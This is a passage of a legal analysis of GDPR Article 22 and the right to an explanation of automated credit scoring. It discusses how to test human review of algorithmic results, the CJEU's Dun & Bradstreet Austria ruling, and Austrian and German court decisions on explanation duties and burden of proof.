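The first and third reviewers have the same agreement rate, although one is perfect and the other does not read the files. On average, 30 random changes correct only about one of the 30 errors, leave the other 29 in place and add 29 new ones. Employees who know that their manager expects some disagreement might well change results at random.

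The second reviewer has a slightly higher rate, but a small sample would not reveal the difference. If each result has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that 50 files contain no errors is 0.97 to the power of 50, or about 22%. A careful employee who changed nothing in 50 files may therefore have found nothing to change. After 1,000 files that explanation would be practically impossible, but only if the 3% error rate is correct. The company often doesn't know the error rate, and finding it out is one purpose of the review.

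The usefulness of the agreement rate therefore depends on how good the software is. For the passenger matches, where at least five in six were wrong, an official who confirmed 97% of them could not have been reviewing them properly. With accurate software, a court needs other evidence:

- Reasons. A note that mentions a fact the software did not have, such as a jobseeker's debts or a driver's explanation for cancelled rides, shows that the employee added something. A standard sentence copied into every file doesn't.
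- Time per case. An employee who closes 400 files in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. This can prove that a review was impossible, but a long time proves less, because a file can stay open on the screen while nobody reads it.
- Overrides. It matters less how many results an employee changed than whether the changes were right, and whether they followed from new information.
- Planted errors. The company can mix in fictional files in which the software's result is clearly wrong. If there are 20 of them, the random reviewer in the example has about a 2% chance of correcting three or more, while a diligent one should correct most.

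Planting errors in fictional files is the most direct of the four tests, and it doesn't require knowing the software's general error rate. The company has to keep the fictional files away from real accounts and make the errors realistic, because an employee could catch an absurd error without reviewing the file carefully.

None of this fully establishes whether the score was decisive, which was the question in the job-centre case. A diligent reviewer might agree with accurate software in 97% of cases because she reached the same conclusion independently, or because the score persuaded her. To find out which, the company could have employees decide a sample of cases before they see the score, and compare those decisions with the ones they make in similar cases after seeing it. If the decisions hardly differ, the score has little influence, however high the agreement rate.

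### Do people correct the machine?

Experiments give reason for doubt. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

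The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less biased by gender when they used the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The results are relevant to Article 22 because loans and recruitment are the two examples in recital 71 and the participants did this kind of work for a living. However, an experiment cannot reproduce everything about a real job, and the participants did not have to face a rejected applicant.

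In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misclassified most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The study was small, with only five radiologists in that group, and its results may not apply to tasks as different as interviewing jobseekers.

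Other results are more encouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people in the Netherlands responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. In three experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. Participants in an earlier experiment had followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, but the civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent childcare benefits scandal had made them more aware of algorithmic discrimination. This partly supports the Austrian court's confidence in training. But the experiments compared two kinds of adviser, so they do not show that officials reliably notice when an algorithm is wrong.

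A procedural test may still be consistent with Article 22 despite these findings. The article covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and a poor decision made by a human is still a human decision. The difficulty is proving that the employee exercised independent judgment. A court may infer this from authority, training and a complete file, which are easy to document, but the radiologists had the expertise and the images, and a wrong suggestion still misled many of them.

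The Austrian court was entitled to say that general research about human behaviour did not show how AMS counsellors would behave. But the AMS's guidelines did not show this either, and by 2025 better evidence probably could not be obtained. A company with a running system, however, can test its reviewers and give the court the results. If it has never done so, a judge has good reason to give its protocols less weight.

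Reviewers would not learn from testing alone what to do differently. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. The CJEU required much the same guidance for passenger data, but WP251 does not include it.

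## What explanation must a person be given?

An applicant who asks a human to review an automated refusal can point to a mistake only if she knows what counted against her. Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU held that this requires the controller to tell her, concisely and intelligibly, which procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The controller does not normally have to disclose its formula, and disclosing the formula alone would not be enough.

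### A refusal over €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract costing €10 a month with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian supervisory authority, the DSB, which ordered D&B to explain the logic involved. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrets protected everything it had not told CK. D&B had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the court held that CK could not understand from this how D&B had reached its forecast, and that D&B had to give her meaningful information or at least proper reasons why it could not. The ruling became final.

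The court had not specified what D&B must tell her, however, and D&B told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so because it thought D&B had already said enough. CK sued again, this time in the Vienna Administrative Court, which now had to determine exactly what D&B must do. It appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the following:

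- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when a model treats everyone in an age band alike

D&B would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised.

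The Vienna court had good reason to consider such extensive disclosure. D&B's score for CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of D&B's assessment. The court reasoned that if CK could not check an explanation, any controller could give a false one. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU for a preliminary ruling. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided SCHUFA. The Vienna court then maintained its questions, because that judgment had not settled how detailed an explanation must be.

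### What the controller must explain

The wording of Article 15(1)(h) differs between languages. Some versions describe the information as useful or relevant and others as important, while the English word "meaningful" can suggest either that it has some value or that people can understand it. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary. To interpret "logic involved", it looked at the Czech and Polish texts, whose terms translate as "procedure" and "principles", and used both words in its ruling.

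Under paragraph 66, the person may require the controller to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to automatically obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile, from her data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, as Article 12(1) requires of everything a controller tells people under Article 15.

The words "actually applied" mattered in CK's case because there were two contradictory assessments. If D&B had withheld the profile it made for the operator, she could demand it as part of her personal data. D&B would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had shown her, and how it obtained the result the operator used. A controller therefore cannot satisfy a request by explaining a more favourable score that played no part in the decision.

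The CJEU based the duty to explain mainly on the right to contest the decision. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would not serve their purpose if the person could not understand the reasons for the decision before she responded (paragraphs 55 and 56). This implies that the explanation should arrive before the controller deals with her objection, since it is of little use afterwards.

Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions one, but recitals are not binding, and Article 22(3) does not include it among the safeguards. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that no such right existed. Richard de la Tour cited their article but disagreed, and the CJEU followed him. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them.

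Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard (paragraph 59). A formula can be accurate and still not tell most people why the operator refused them. A description of every step may include the reason, but the person has to find it among all the technical operations. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it, and the person must still be able to understand which of her data the controller used (paragraph 61).

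For profiling like D&B's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The judges left the assessment to the Vienna court and did not exclude other methods. As the German consumer federation vzbv (2025) observed, the CJEU did not specify which items of information a controller must give.

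### One score and three replies

Suppose that a credit agency scores applicants for a mobile phone operator, which accepts anyone with at least 560 points. The agency calculates the score as follows:

Score = 650 − 90L − 25M − 15A + 8Y

L is the number of late payments in the past three years, M the number of changes of address in the past five, A the number of credit applications in the past year, and Y the age of the person's oldest bank account in years. One applicant has made one late payment, moved twice, applied for credit four times and opened her oldest account five years ago. Her score is 650 − 90 − 50 − 60 + 40 = 490, and the operator refuses her. She asks the agency to explain the score.

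If the agency sends her only the formula above, without her data or the meaning of the letters, the reply fails under paragraph 61 because she can't tell which of her data the agency used. This is so even though the agency might argue that the CJEU rejected only complex formulas and that this one is short. Real formulas are usually much longer. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA's older scoring drew on more than 250 possible factors. Including the formula would be fine if the agency also explained each letter and filled in her numbers. Richard de la Tour expressly allows controllers to add technical details, provided that the person also gets an explanation she can follow. Adding thirty pages on how the software retrieves records, converts dates and rounds values would not make the reply sufficient.

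**"Payment history".** The agency writes that her score "reflects your payment history and other information relevant to creditworthiness". This is short and easy to read, but the agency could send it to every applicant, so it doesn't explain what the agency did with her data. It is also misleading, because the late payment accounts for only 90 of the 200 points she lost. The other 110 come from her moves and credit applications. The Austrian court found even D&B's slightly more specific statement about "equal weighting" inadequate.

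**The data and the effect of changing them.** The agency lists the four items it used, tells her that she scored 490, and shows what her score would have been without each item:

| Item left out | Score | Enough for the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| One late payment | 580 | Yes |
| Two changes of address | 540 | No |
| Four credit applications | 550 | No |
| Five-year-old bank account | 450 | No |

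This reply probably satisfies the ruling, if the figures are correct and the agency adds a sentence on how it combines the items. She can see which data counted, in which direction and by how much, and can use this to contest the refusal. If the late payment belongs to a previous tenant, she can have the record corrected and ask for a new decision. If she applied four times only to compare offers for the same loan, she can argue that this is no sign of financial trouble.

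The agency may not know what belongs in the third column, because the operator sets the minimum score. In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) suspect that CK's operator also had a fixed minimum, and they note that the operator's refusal was not part of the proceedings. An agency that doesn't know the minimum can only explain how the score would have changed. The applicant then has to ask the operator whether the new score would have been enough. If the operator's software refused her without meaningful human review, the operator must also give her its own explanation.

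### Where the judges stopped short of the Advocate General

Richard de la Tour had proposed a somewhat stricter duty in September 2024. The CJEU adopted most of his reasoning but left out several of his details:

| Subject | Advocate General, 2024 | CJEU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The controller need not disclose it | A complex formula alone is not enough, and full disclosure is not necessarily required |
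| Weights | The controller should describe the criteria and their weighting | No express requirement |
| Checking the explanation | The person must be able to verify that the method led to the result | The explanation must describe what the controller actually did |
| Help in understanding | Anonymised examples of similar cases | The effect of changed data |
| Trade secrets | The authority or court weighs the interests | The same |

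Controllers could use the omission of weights to argue that they need not disclose them. De la Tour relied on the Working Party's guidelines, which recommend disclosing factors and their aggregate weights, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required of Uber and Ola. The CJEU also quoted the guidelines, but not that passage. In practice, this argument often won't help controllers much. Once the applicant in the example knows that her score would have been 580 without the late payment, she also knows that the late payment lowered it by 90 points.

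The Advocate General wanted the information to be complete enough for the person to check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The Court did not adopt this stricter test. It said that a person can check whether the controller's data about her are correct, but it based that right on the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves. The applicant in the example can therefore check whether she paid late, but she has to trust the agency that a late payment takes 90 points off her score, unless an authority or a court looks into it.

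The Vienna court had feared that a person could be given a false explanation and be unable to detect it, and CK's contradictory scores gave that fear some support. The CJEU only partly resolved this concern. A false explanation breaches Article 15(1)(h), but the person may still have no way of discovering that it is false.

### What happens when the controller claims a trade secret

D&B had refused to say more because it regarded its method as a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because of this, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to Richard de la Tour, the Austrian Supreme Court counts profiling algorithms among such secrets. He thought conflicts would be rare, because a controller does not have to disclose its algorithm in the first place. For the remaining cases,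 the CJEU laid down a procedure (paragraphs 74 and 76):

1. The controller gives the information it considers protected to the supervisory authority or the court. This applies to trade secrets and to other people's personal data.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the interests of the controller and of anyone else affected.
3. It decides how much the person may see.

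The judges took this approach from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment that allows a national court to examine personal data itself before deciding whether to disclose all or part of them to the other side. Handing over a secret does not by itself end its protection, but the controller no longer makes the final decision on what counts as a secret, and it still can't withhold all information.

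Under paragraph 4(6) of Austria's Data Protection Act, a person generally had no right of access if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law bars such a provision because the competing interests must be weighed case by case, and a member state may not fix the result in advance (paragraph 75 of the judgment). An Austrian court can still examine a formula and decide to keep it secret.

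The Vienna court had asked what rights the person should have in these proceedings if only the court sees the material, but the CJEU did not answer in any detail. She may have to argue about a document she has never read. In litigation over the misuse of trade secrets, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets judges restrict access to a small group, which must include at least one individual from each side and their lawyers. A national court might do the same under Article 15(1)(h), although the CJEU did not require it.

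Not every court changed course at once. Five weeks after the judgment, LG München II (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a controller could withhold its scoring algorithm as a trade secret under Article 15(4). That is defensible for the algorithm itself, since the person is not normally entitled to it. But a controller can no longer answer a request for an explanation merely by citing trade secrets.

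### How specific must the explanation be?

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), or DSB, wrote to the trade association for Austrian credit agencies on 11 March 2025, within two weeks of the ruling. It told the agencies to expect a high standard. A general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough, and the answer had to deal with the individual case. Agencies that relied on trade secrets might have to submit the material to the DSB. The DSB would apply the ruling immediately and could fine agencies that failed to answer properly or to cooperate. The circular does not bind the courts, but an agency that received it could hardly claim not to have known about the ruling.

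The Bayreuth Regional Court turned the CJEU's suggestion about changed data into an enforceable order in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). Every bank the claimant had asked for a consumer loan of about €2,500 to €3,000 had refused her. The court ordered the credit agency to explain the scores it had sent out on 19 occasions. For each score, the agency had to list the stored data it had used and state what the score would have been without each item. This is the same information as in the table for the invented applicant, apart from the operator's threshold.

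The judges in Bayreuth gave a practical reason for choosing this form. People who know what lowers their score can try to avoid it, but a mathematical derivation would not help them and would mainly interest the agency's competitors. The court saw no danger that anyone could rebuild the scoring system from such answers. It also thought the agency's market position depended less on its software than on the many customers that report data to it.

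That confidence is reasonable for a complicated model but not for a simple one. In the example, a competitor who knew that the score adds up points could work out the entire formula from the applicant's single letter. An honest explanation reveals more about a model that is easy to explain, so an agency with a simple points system has a better claim that disclosure would harm it than an agency with a complex model. It still has to put that claim to an authority or a court.

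The Bayreuth court also awarded the claimant €3,000. She had told the court that she felt like an outcast. The court accepted that the banks might have refused her even if the agency had complied with the GDPR, but compensated her for feeling powerless because she did not know which data counted for or against her.

The Wiesbaden court required a similar degree of detail in OQ's case. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must list the factors in order of their influence on her score, from most to least important, and explain how changes to individual data would have altered it. It must also explain why those kinds of data help to predict default, whether data about her neighbourhood played a part, and why the result counted as a high risk. The last requirement made sense because she had met her mortgage commitments. SCHUFA need not disclose its exact coefficients or the make-up of its comparison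 groups.

The Wiesbaden order goes further than the CJEU's judgment in one respect, by requiring the agency to explain why a factor is relevant to creditworthiness. An applicant who is shown how different data would change her score can learn that two house moves lowered it by 50 points, but not why the agency thinks moving house helps predict whether she will pay her bills. That reason is more useful to her if she wants to argue that the factor is unfair.

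In June 2026, the Austrian Administrative Court rejected a consumer's demand for the general statistics behind his credit rating, which he had claimed as part of his own personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that an economic statistic that applies to many people does not become one person's data just because an agency uses it to calculate that person's score. The court expressly left open whether the credit agency must disclose such values as part of the logic involved. Under the CJEU's standard, the agency should have to disclose them only as far as the consumer needs them to understand his result.

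### Firms that did not explain

On 28 May 2025 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court applied the CJEU's ruling in case W108 2230691-1. Someone had complained in December 2018 about a three-page answer from a credit agency. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025), the agency denied making any automated decisions and claimed that it held no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings revealed that in 2016 and 2018 the agency had sent enquiring companies a score of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2, both indicating very good creditworthiness.

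The agency also invoked trade secrets, but it did not specify which information was secret or submit the material the court repeatedly requested. The court therefore rejected this argument without weighing the competing interests. It gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The agency also had to state more precisely why it processed the data, because phrases such as "providing credit information" did not let the person check which data served which purpose.

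More than six years had passed since the complaint. The scores became known only because a court was already investigating, which supports the Vienna court's worry that people can't detect an incomplete answer on their own.

In another Austrian case, the DSB ruled in September 2025 on the "RiskIndicator", a score from the credit agency KSV1870 (decision published by the privacy organisation noyb, 2025). The DSB found that the agency had unlawfully calculated and passed on the score by automated means. It also found a breach of Article 14(2)(g), because the agency had not told the complainant about the automated decision-making or given understandable information about the logic involved. That duty applies even if nobody requests the information, and the CJEU treats it and the right of access as parts of a whole.

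Hamburg's supervisory authority, the HmbBfDI, fined a financial company €492,000 for similar failings. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not give them adequate information. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company had cooperated and worked hard to improve its procedure.

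According to its published reasons, the authority fined the company for failing to explain its refusals. It did not accuse the company of unlawfully leaving the decisions to software. A lender with a valid exception under Article 22(2) therefore still runs a substantial risk of a fine if its staff can't say why the software refused someone. The authority did not name the company or describe what was missing from its answers, so other lenders can learn little about how much they must explain. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said only that anyone who lets software decide about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly.

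### Does a complex model allow a faithful explanation?

The CJEU requires an explanation that is both intelligible and true to what the controller did. These aims can conflict when the controller uses a complex model, such as a neural network, which may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no short statement can capture. An explanation that most people can follow will then leave out much of the calculation and may get parts of it wrong.

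Explaining how the result would change if the data were different avoids part of this difficulty, because the controller can run the real model again with one item altered. If removing a late payment raises the score from 490 to 580, the controller can report that accurately however complicated the model is. But this is only one fact about the model, and the controller chooses which facts to report.

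Langenbucher and Bauer regard this choice as the main weakness of the ruling. Only the scoring company can run the model, and it has an interest in examples that make its decisions look good. The agency in the example could truthfully tell the applicant only that she would have passed without the late payment. She would not find out that her moves and credit applications together were just as decisive, since she would have scored 600 if both were removed. The agency could thus avoid a challenge to its use of those two factors, even if she had a strong argument against it.

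A fixed format keeps an agency from picking only the convenient examples. Under the Bayreuth order the agency must report on every item it used, and under the Wiesbaden order the agency must start with the most influential one. But leaving out one item at a time can still hide the combined effect of several items. Suppose an agency deducts 90 points once for late payments, however many a person has, and an applicant with two scores 490. Leaving out either late payment doesn't change her score, so neither seems to matter, but leaving out both raises it to 580. The Bayreuth court anticipated this and ordered the agency to group similar items that have no effect individually.

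Its order does not cover the same problem when the items are of different kinds. If the model deducts the 90 points for either a late payment or an overdrawn account, and the applicant has both, removing only one would not change her score. The agency could therefore report that neither had an effect, leaving her bad score unexplained. A court could also require the agency to test combinations, but 250 factors form more than 31,000 pairs, and somebody would have to decide which to show her.

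Langenbucher and Bauer accept that companies can explain an individual score without revealing the whole model. Mathematical methods can also condense a complex system into a form that consumers, or at least experts, understand. But they object that the experts need access to the model to do this, and the CJEU gave the person no general right to that access. They propose that a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, examine the model and produce standardised explanations for anyone who asks.

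The trade-secret procedure gives supervisory authorities and courts a small part of that role, because they can compare what the controller wants to hide with what it told the person. But they can do this only when somebody brings a case and the controller claims protection, so a misleading explanation that nobody challenges goes unexamined. The intermediary would be more useful to ordinary applicants, although it would need technical staff and a legal basis that the GDPR does not provide.

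A controller can also avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a simpler model. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria, with published point values that people can add up themselves. The Wiesbaden court held the announcement against SCHUFA because it saw no plausible reason to keep the old score secret when the company had promised full transparency for the new one.

Publishing the points has not always made it clear to people why their score changed. vzbv (2026) analysed cases that people had brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Some reported that their score had dropped markedly when the scoring system changed, although their finances and payment behaviour had stayed the same. Those who asked SCHUFA for the reason did not always learn which factors were responsible or how much weight they had. People with complaints are not a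 representative sample, so the analysis doesn't show how common these problems are.

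## Must a person prove that an automated decision was made about them?

Credit agencies calculate a new score whenever a bank, landlord or online shop asks for one. The person concerned rarely sees this happen, and may not know which firms used the score or how heavily they relied on it. Yet since the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's duty to explain its logic under Article 15(1)(h) has depended on how heavily the firm relies on the score. On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court held that a merely possible influence on a decision is not enough. Several German higher regional courts had already taken a similar view.

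### A score looked up in 2019

The judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (the Administrative Court) in case Ra 2026/04/0002 concerns a single query, made on 14 April 2019, in which a mail-order company looked up a man's score in a credit agency's database. Such a company may check a customer's credit standing before letting him pay by invoice or in instalments, and its software can automatically refuse if the result is negative. Nobody established whether the company had refused this man anything.

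He asked the agency for his data in April 2021 and complained to the DSB three months later. In January 2022 the DSB found that the agency had not given him the information required by Article 15(1)(h), and ordered it to do so. The agency appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled against it on 17 November 2025. The court considered it enough that the score was a decisive factor in how the agency's customers dealt with people, whether or not a contract had actually failed because of it.

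The agency appealed again and won. It asked whether the right to an explanation requires a concrete decision, or whether it is enough that the agency might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, at some time". That wording favoured the agency's side.

The Administrative Court annulled the ruling because the lower court had made no findings about a specific decision or its effect on the man. Without those findings, the judges could not assess whether the score had decisively influenced the mail-order company, or whether the company's decision had significantly affected him. The general finding that scores are decisive for the agency's customers was not enough (paragraph 16).

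The judges called this settled case law. On 17 December 2025, in case Ro 2023/04/0029, their court rejected the view that a possible effect on the person is enough. The June judgment refers to that ruling for the detailed reasons and also cites rulings of 22 January 2026 (Ra 2025/04/0168) and 21 May 2026 (Ra 2026/04/0066). The condition goes back to the 2023 job-centre case, in which the court asked whether a profile was decisive for "a particular further decision". The lower court could not have taken the December judgment into account because it had ruled a month earlier.

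The Administrative Court did not say that the man had to prove that an automated decision was made about him. Austrian administrative courts investigate the facts on their own initiative, and the judges faulted the lower court for not doing so. The lower court can now ask the mail-order company what it did with the score, although after seven years the company may no longer know. If the company did make him pay in advance, the court will also have to decide whether that affected him significantly.

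### What the Munich judges wanted to see

In a German civil court, the person who sues must normally state and prove the facts. The Munich Higher Regional Court applied this rule strictly on 14 July 2025 in case 5 U 3606/24 e, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025). The claimant wanted the court to declare a credit agency's automated scoring of him unlawful, stop it, award him damages and make the agency explain its calculation. In a notice to which he could still respond, the judges said they intended to dismiss his appeal because it obviously had no prospect of success.

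According to the court, Article 22(1) protects people from being subject to a decision and does not prohibit an agency from calculating a score. The claimant therefore had to show that a firm had made a decision about him that depended decisively on the score. He mentioned "various contracts" he had been unable to conclude, but gave no date, firm or subject for any of them. At the earlier hearing he had said that he had the rejections "digitally somewhere". The judges replied that he knew what he had applied for, and could have submitted the rejections or named an employee of the firm as a witness. Because he had not shown any decision under Article 22, he also had no right to information about the logic involved (paragraph 38).

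That is a reasonable answer to a claimant who names no refusal. But the judges also wrote that he would have to prove that the score decisively guided every credit decision about him (paragraph 27). That requirement makes sense only for his demand that the agency stop all automated scoring of him. Someone who wants an explanation of one past score should not have to prove anything about other decisions.

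The same court had used almost identical reasoning on 23 May 2025 in *Bonitätsscore, Scoringverfahren, Datenschutzverletzung* (2025). The headnote to a third Munich decision, *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung* (2025), is even stricter, requiring proof that the third party's decision rested "decisively and exclusively" on the score. However, editors rather than judges wrote that headnote, and the CJEU did not require exclusive reliance.

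### When the claimant can name the bank

The Nuremberg Higher Regional Court had a more difficult case in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). In July 2022 the agency had told three lenders that the claimant was a "very critical risk", with a probability of payment below 4%. He also cited two specific refusals, of an overdraft and a property loan.

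He still failed. For the property loan, the agency had sent the lender entries from the public debtors' register but no score. For the overdraft, the bank's email referred to the agency's data, which could have meant the two payment defaults and the register entry that the agency had reported, rather than a score. The judges thought a bank would normally refuse credit on those facts, whatever the score.

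When only the defendant knows the relevant facts, a German court may require it to give details and treat the claim as admitted if it does not. The Nuremberg judges refused to apply this rule because they thought the agency knows as little as the claimant about how a bank decides. The Bamberg Higher Regional Court agreed in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). The claimant had only a vague suspicion that they had missed out on a tenancy because of a bad score, and the judges pointed out that another applicant might have offered more rent.

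The Amsterdam litigation was different because Uber had made the decisions itself and held the records. A credit agency does not make the refusal itself, which is a reasonable argument for treating it more leniently. But the argument is weaker if the agency can find out what its customers do.

### Courts that made the proof easier

A claimant told LG Bayreuth, a German regional court, that she had been refused loans, and the credit agency SCHUFA replied that it did not know whether this had happened. In April 2025, the court doubted that SCHUFA was allowed to answer this way, because it has contracts with the banks and could have asked them. The court did not decide the point because it believed the claimant anyway.

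The court still required her to state, for each query in SCHUFA's records, that the firm making it had refused her a specific deal. The judges went through the list with her at the hearing, and she ruled out some entries herself, including one from a newspaper publisher with which she still had a contract. The court also excluded every query that SCHUFA had answered without a score.

For the remaining queries, the court presumed that the banks had relied decisively on the score, because they had paid for it and SCHUFA has a central role in the credit market. SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption, but it offered no evidence of how the banks had decided.

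A month earlier, the Bamberg Regional Court had required less proof in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025). The claimant said he had repaid private loans on time for almost 30 years, but banks had turned him down since 2022. The court reasoned that firms do not pay for irrelevant information. It also relied on letters from banks, only some of which concerned the claimant. Payment is weak evidence on its own, since a bank may buy a score and treat it as one factor among many. The letters about other people show that scores matter in general, but the Austrian judges later considered that kind of finding insufficient.

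The Leipzig Regional Court had gone further in 2024 and accepted an abstract risk of decisive influence. The Nuremberg judges objected, convincingly, that an agency can never completely exclude such a risk, so the CJEU's condition would hardly ever have any effect. Logan reports another success in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. The Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance because of his score, but Logan does not explain how he proved the connection.

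According to PayTechLaw, SCHUFA intended to appeal the Leipzig, Bamberg and Bayreuth judgments. The higher courts can no longer rely on their argument from lending law, because the BGH rejected it in October 2026.

### Does the right depend on a decision?

The courts often deal with two questions together: whether there must have been a concrete decision, and who has to prove it.

Article 22(1) supports the first requirement because it protects people from being subject to a decision. The CJEU also made the agency's responsibility depend on what the recipient does with the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it based the right to an explanation mainly on the right to contest a decision, which a person can use only if a decision has been made about them.

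The main objection to requiring proof is that people can't tell whether an automated decision was made without the information they are asking for. Blasek (2025) illustrates this with a diagram of a refused customer who gets no useful answer from either the bank or the agency. If she must first prove that the score was decisive, she may never get a useful answer.

The structure of the GDPR also supports the objection. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words as Article 15(1)(h) but usually apply before any decision about the person has been made, so it is hard to read those words as requiring a finished decision in Article 15 alone. The Administrative Court did not discuss this in June 2026. It could have replied that Article 15 concerns what has already happened, as the CJEU's phrase about the procedure "actually applied" suggests. But an agency has applied a procedure once it has calculated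 the score, even if no bank has acted on it.

Under an even broader reading, controllers would have to explain the logic behind any profiling, so a person would not need to prove that an automated decision was made. According to slides published by Stiftung Datenschutz (2024), a German data protection foundation, the EDPB holds this view, but it is disputed. The Austrian and German higher courts have rejected it.

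Requiring a concrete decision is compatible with the SCHUFA ruling, because the gap in protection that concerned the CJEU arose when a bank had refused someone. A strict burden of proof is much harder to reconcile with it, because an applicant who has to prove what happened inside the bank can end up with no explanation from either the bank or the credit agency, just as before the ruling. The Nuremberg judges answered that Article 22 also binds the bank. It does, but the gap remains because the bank generally can't explain the agency's score.

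The Bayreuth solution fits the SCHUFA ruling better. Under it, the applicant proves the refusal, which she knows about, and the agency has to show that its customer did not rely decisively on the score. Nuremberg's objection that the agency does not know this is not very strong, because the same judges noted that the agency's contracts forbid customers to rely exclusively on the score. An agency that can impose such a term can also require customers to report how they used the score. The CJEU has not ruled on who bears the burden of proof, so courts in other countries can follow either approach.

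### What a refused customer can do

The customer should first get evidence of the refusal. The Munich judges wanted to know when it happened, which firm was involved and what contract the customer had sought. A rejection letter or email usually shows this, but a telephone call leaves no record unless the customer makes a note.

She should then ask the credit agency for her data, including the scores it sent out and the firms that received them. She should do this soon, because the agency's replies in the Munich and Bamberg cases listed only the scores sent in the previous twelve months. If she doesn't know which agency was involved, she has to start with the firm that refused her, which must tell her where it got her data if it has that information.

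Her next request goes to the firm. She should ask whether software refused her, whether there is a minimum score, what other information counted, and whether a better score would have changed the result. The replies differ a good deal in value:

| Reply | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: "We sent this firm a score on that date" | The firm had the score when it decided | How heavily the firm relied on it |
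| Agency: "We sent payment defaults but no score" | The refusal did not rest on this agency's score | Whether the firm's own software refused her |
| Agency: "We hold no score for you" | At most, that none exists now | Whether the agency sent one earlier |
| Firm: "We refused you because of the agency's data" | Something the agency sent was important | Whether it was the score or a recorded default |
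| Firm: "You were below our minimum score" | The score was decisive | Whether the refusal affected her significantly |
| Firm: "An employee decided" | A person took part | Whether that person simply followed the score |

The Austrian agency that had sent out a rating of 2.02 gave the third reply, according to a ruling on the legal database Jusline. Customers should therefore ask specifically about earlier scores.

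A claim can fail because the effect on the person was not serious enough, even when the reliance on an automated result is clear. Judges in Munich and Nuremberg did not consider the effect serious when an online shop merely insisted on payment in advance. The Nuremberg judges also rejected a complaint about a monthly public transport ticket because prepaid versions were available. It may also help a customer to keep evidence that they could not get the service elsewhere, or could get it only on much worse terms.

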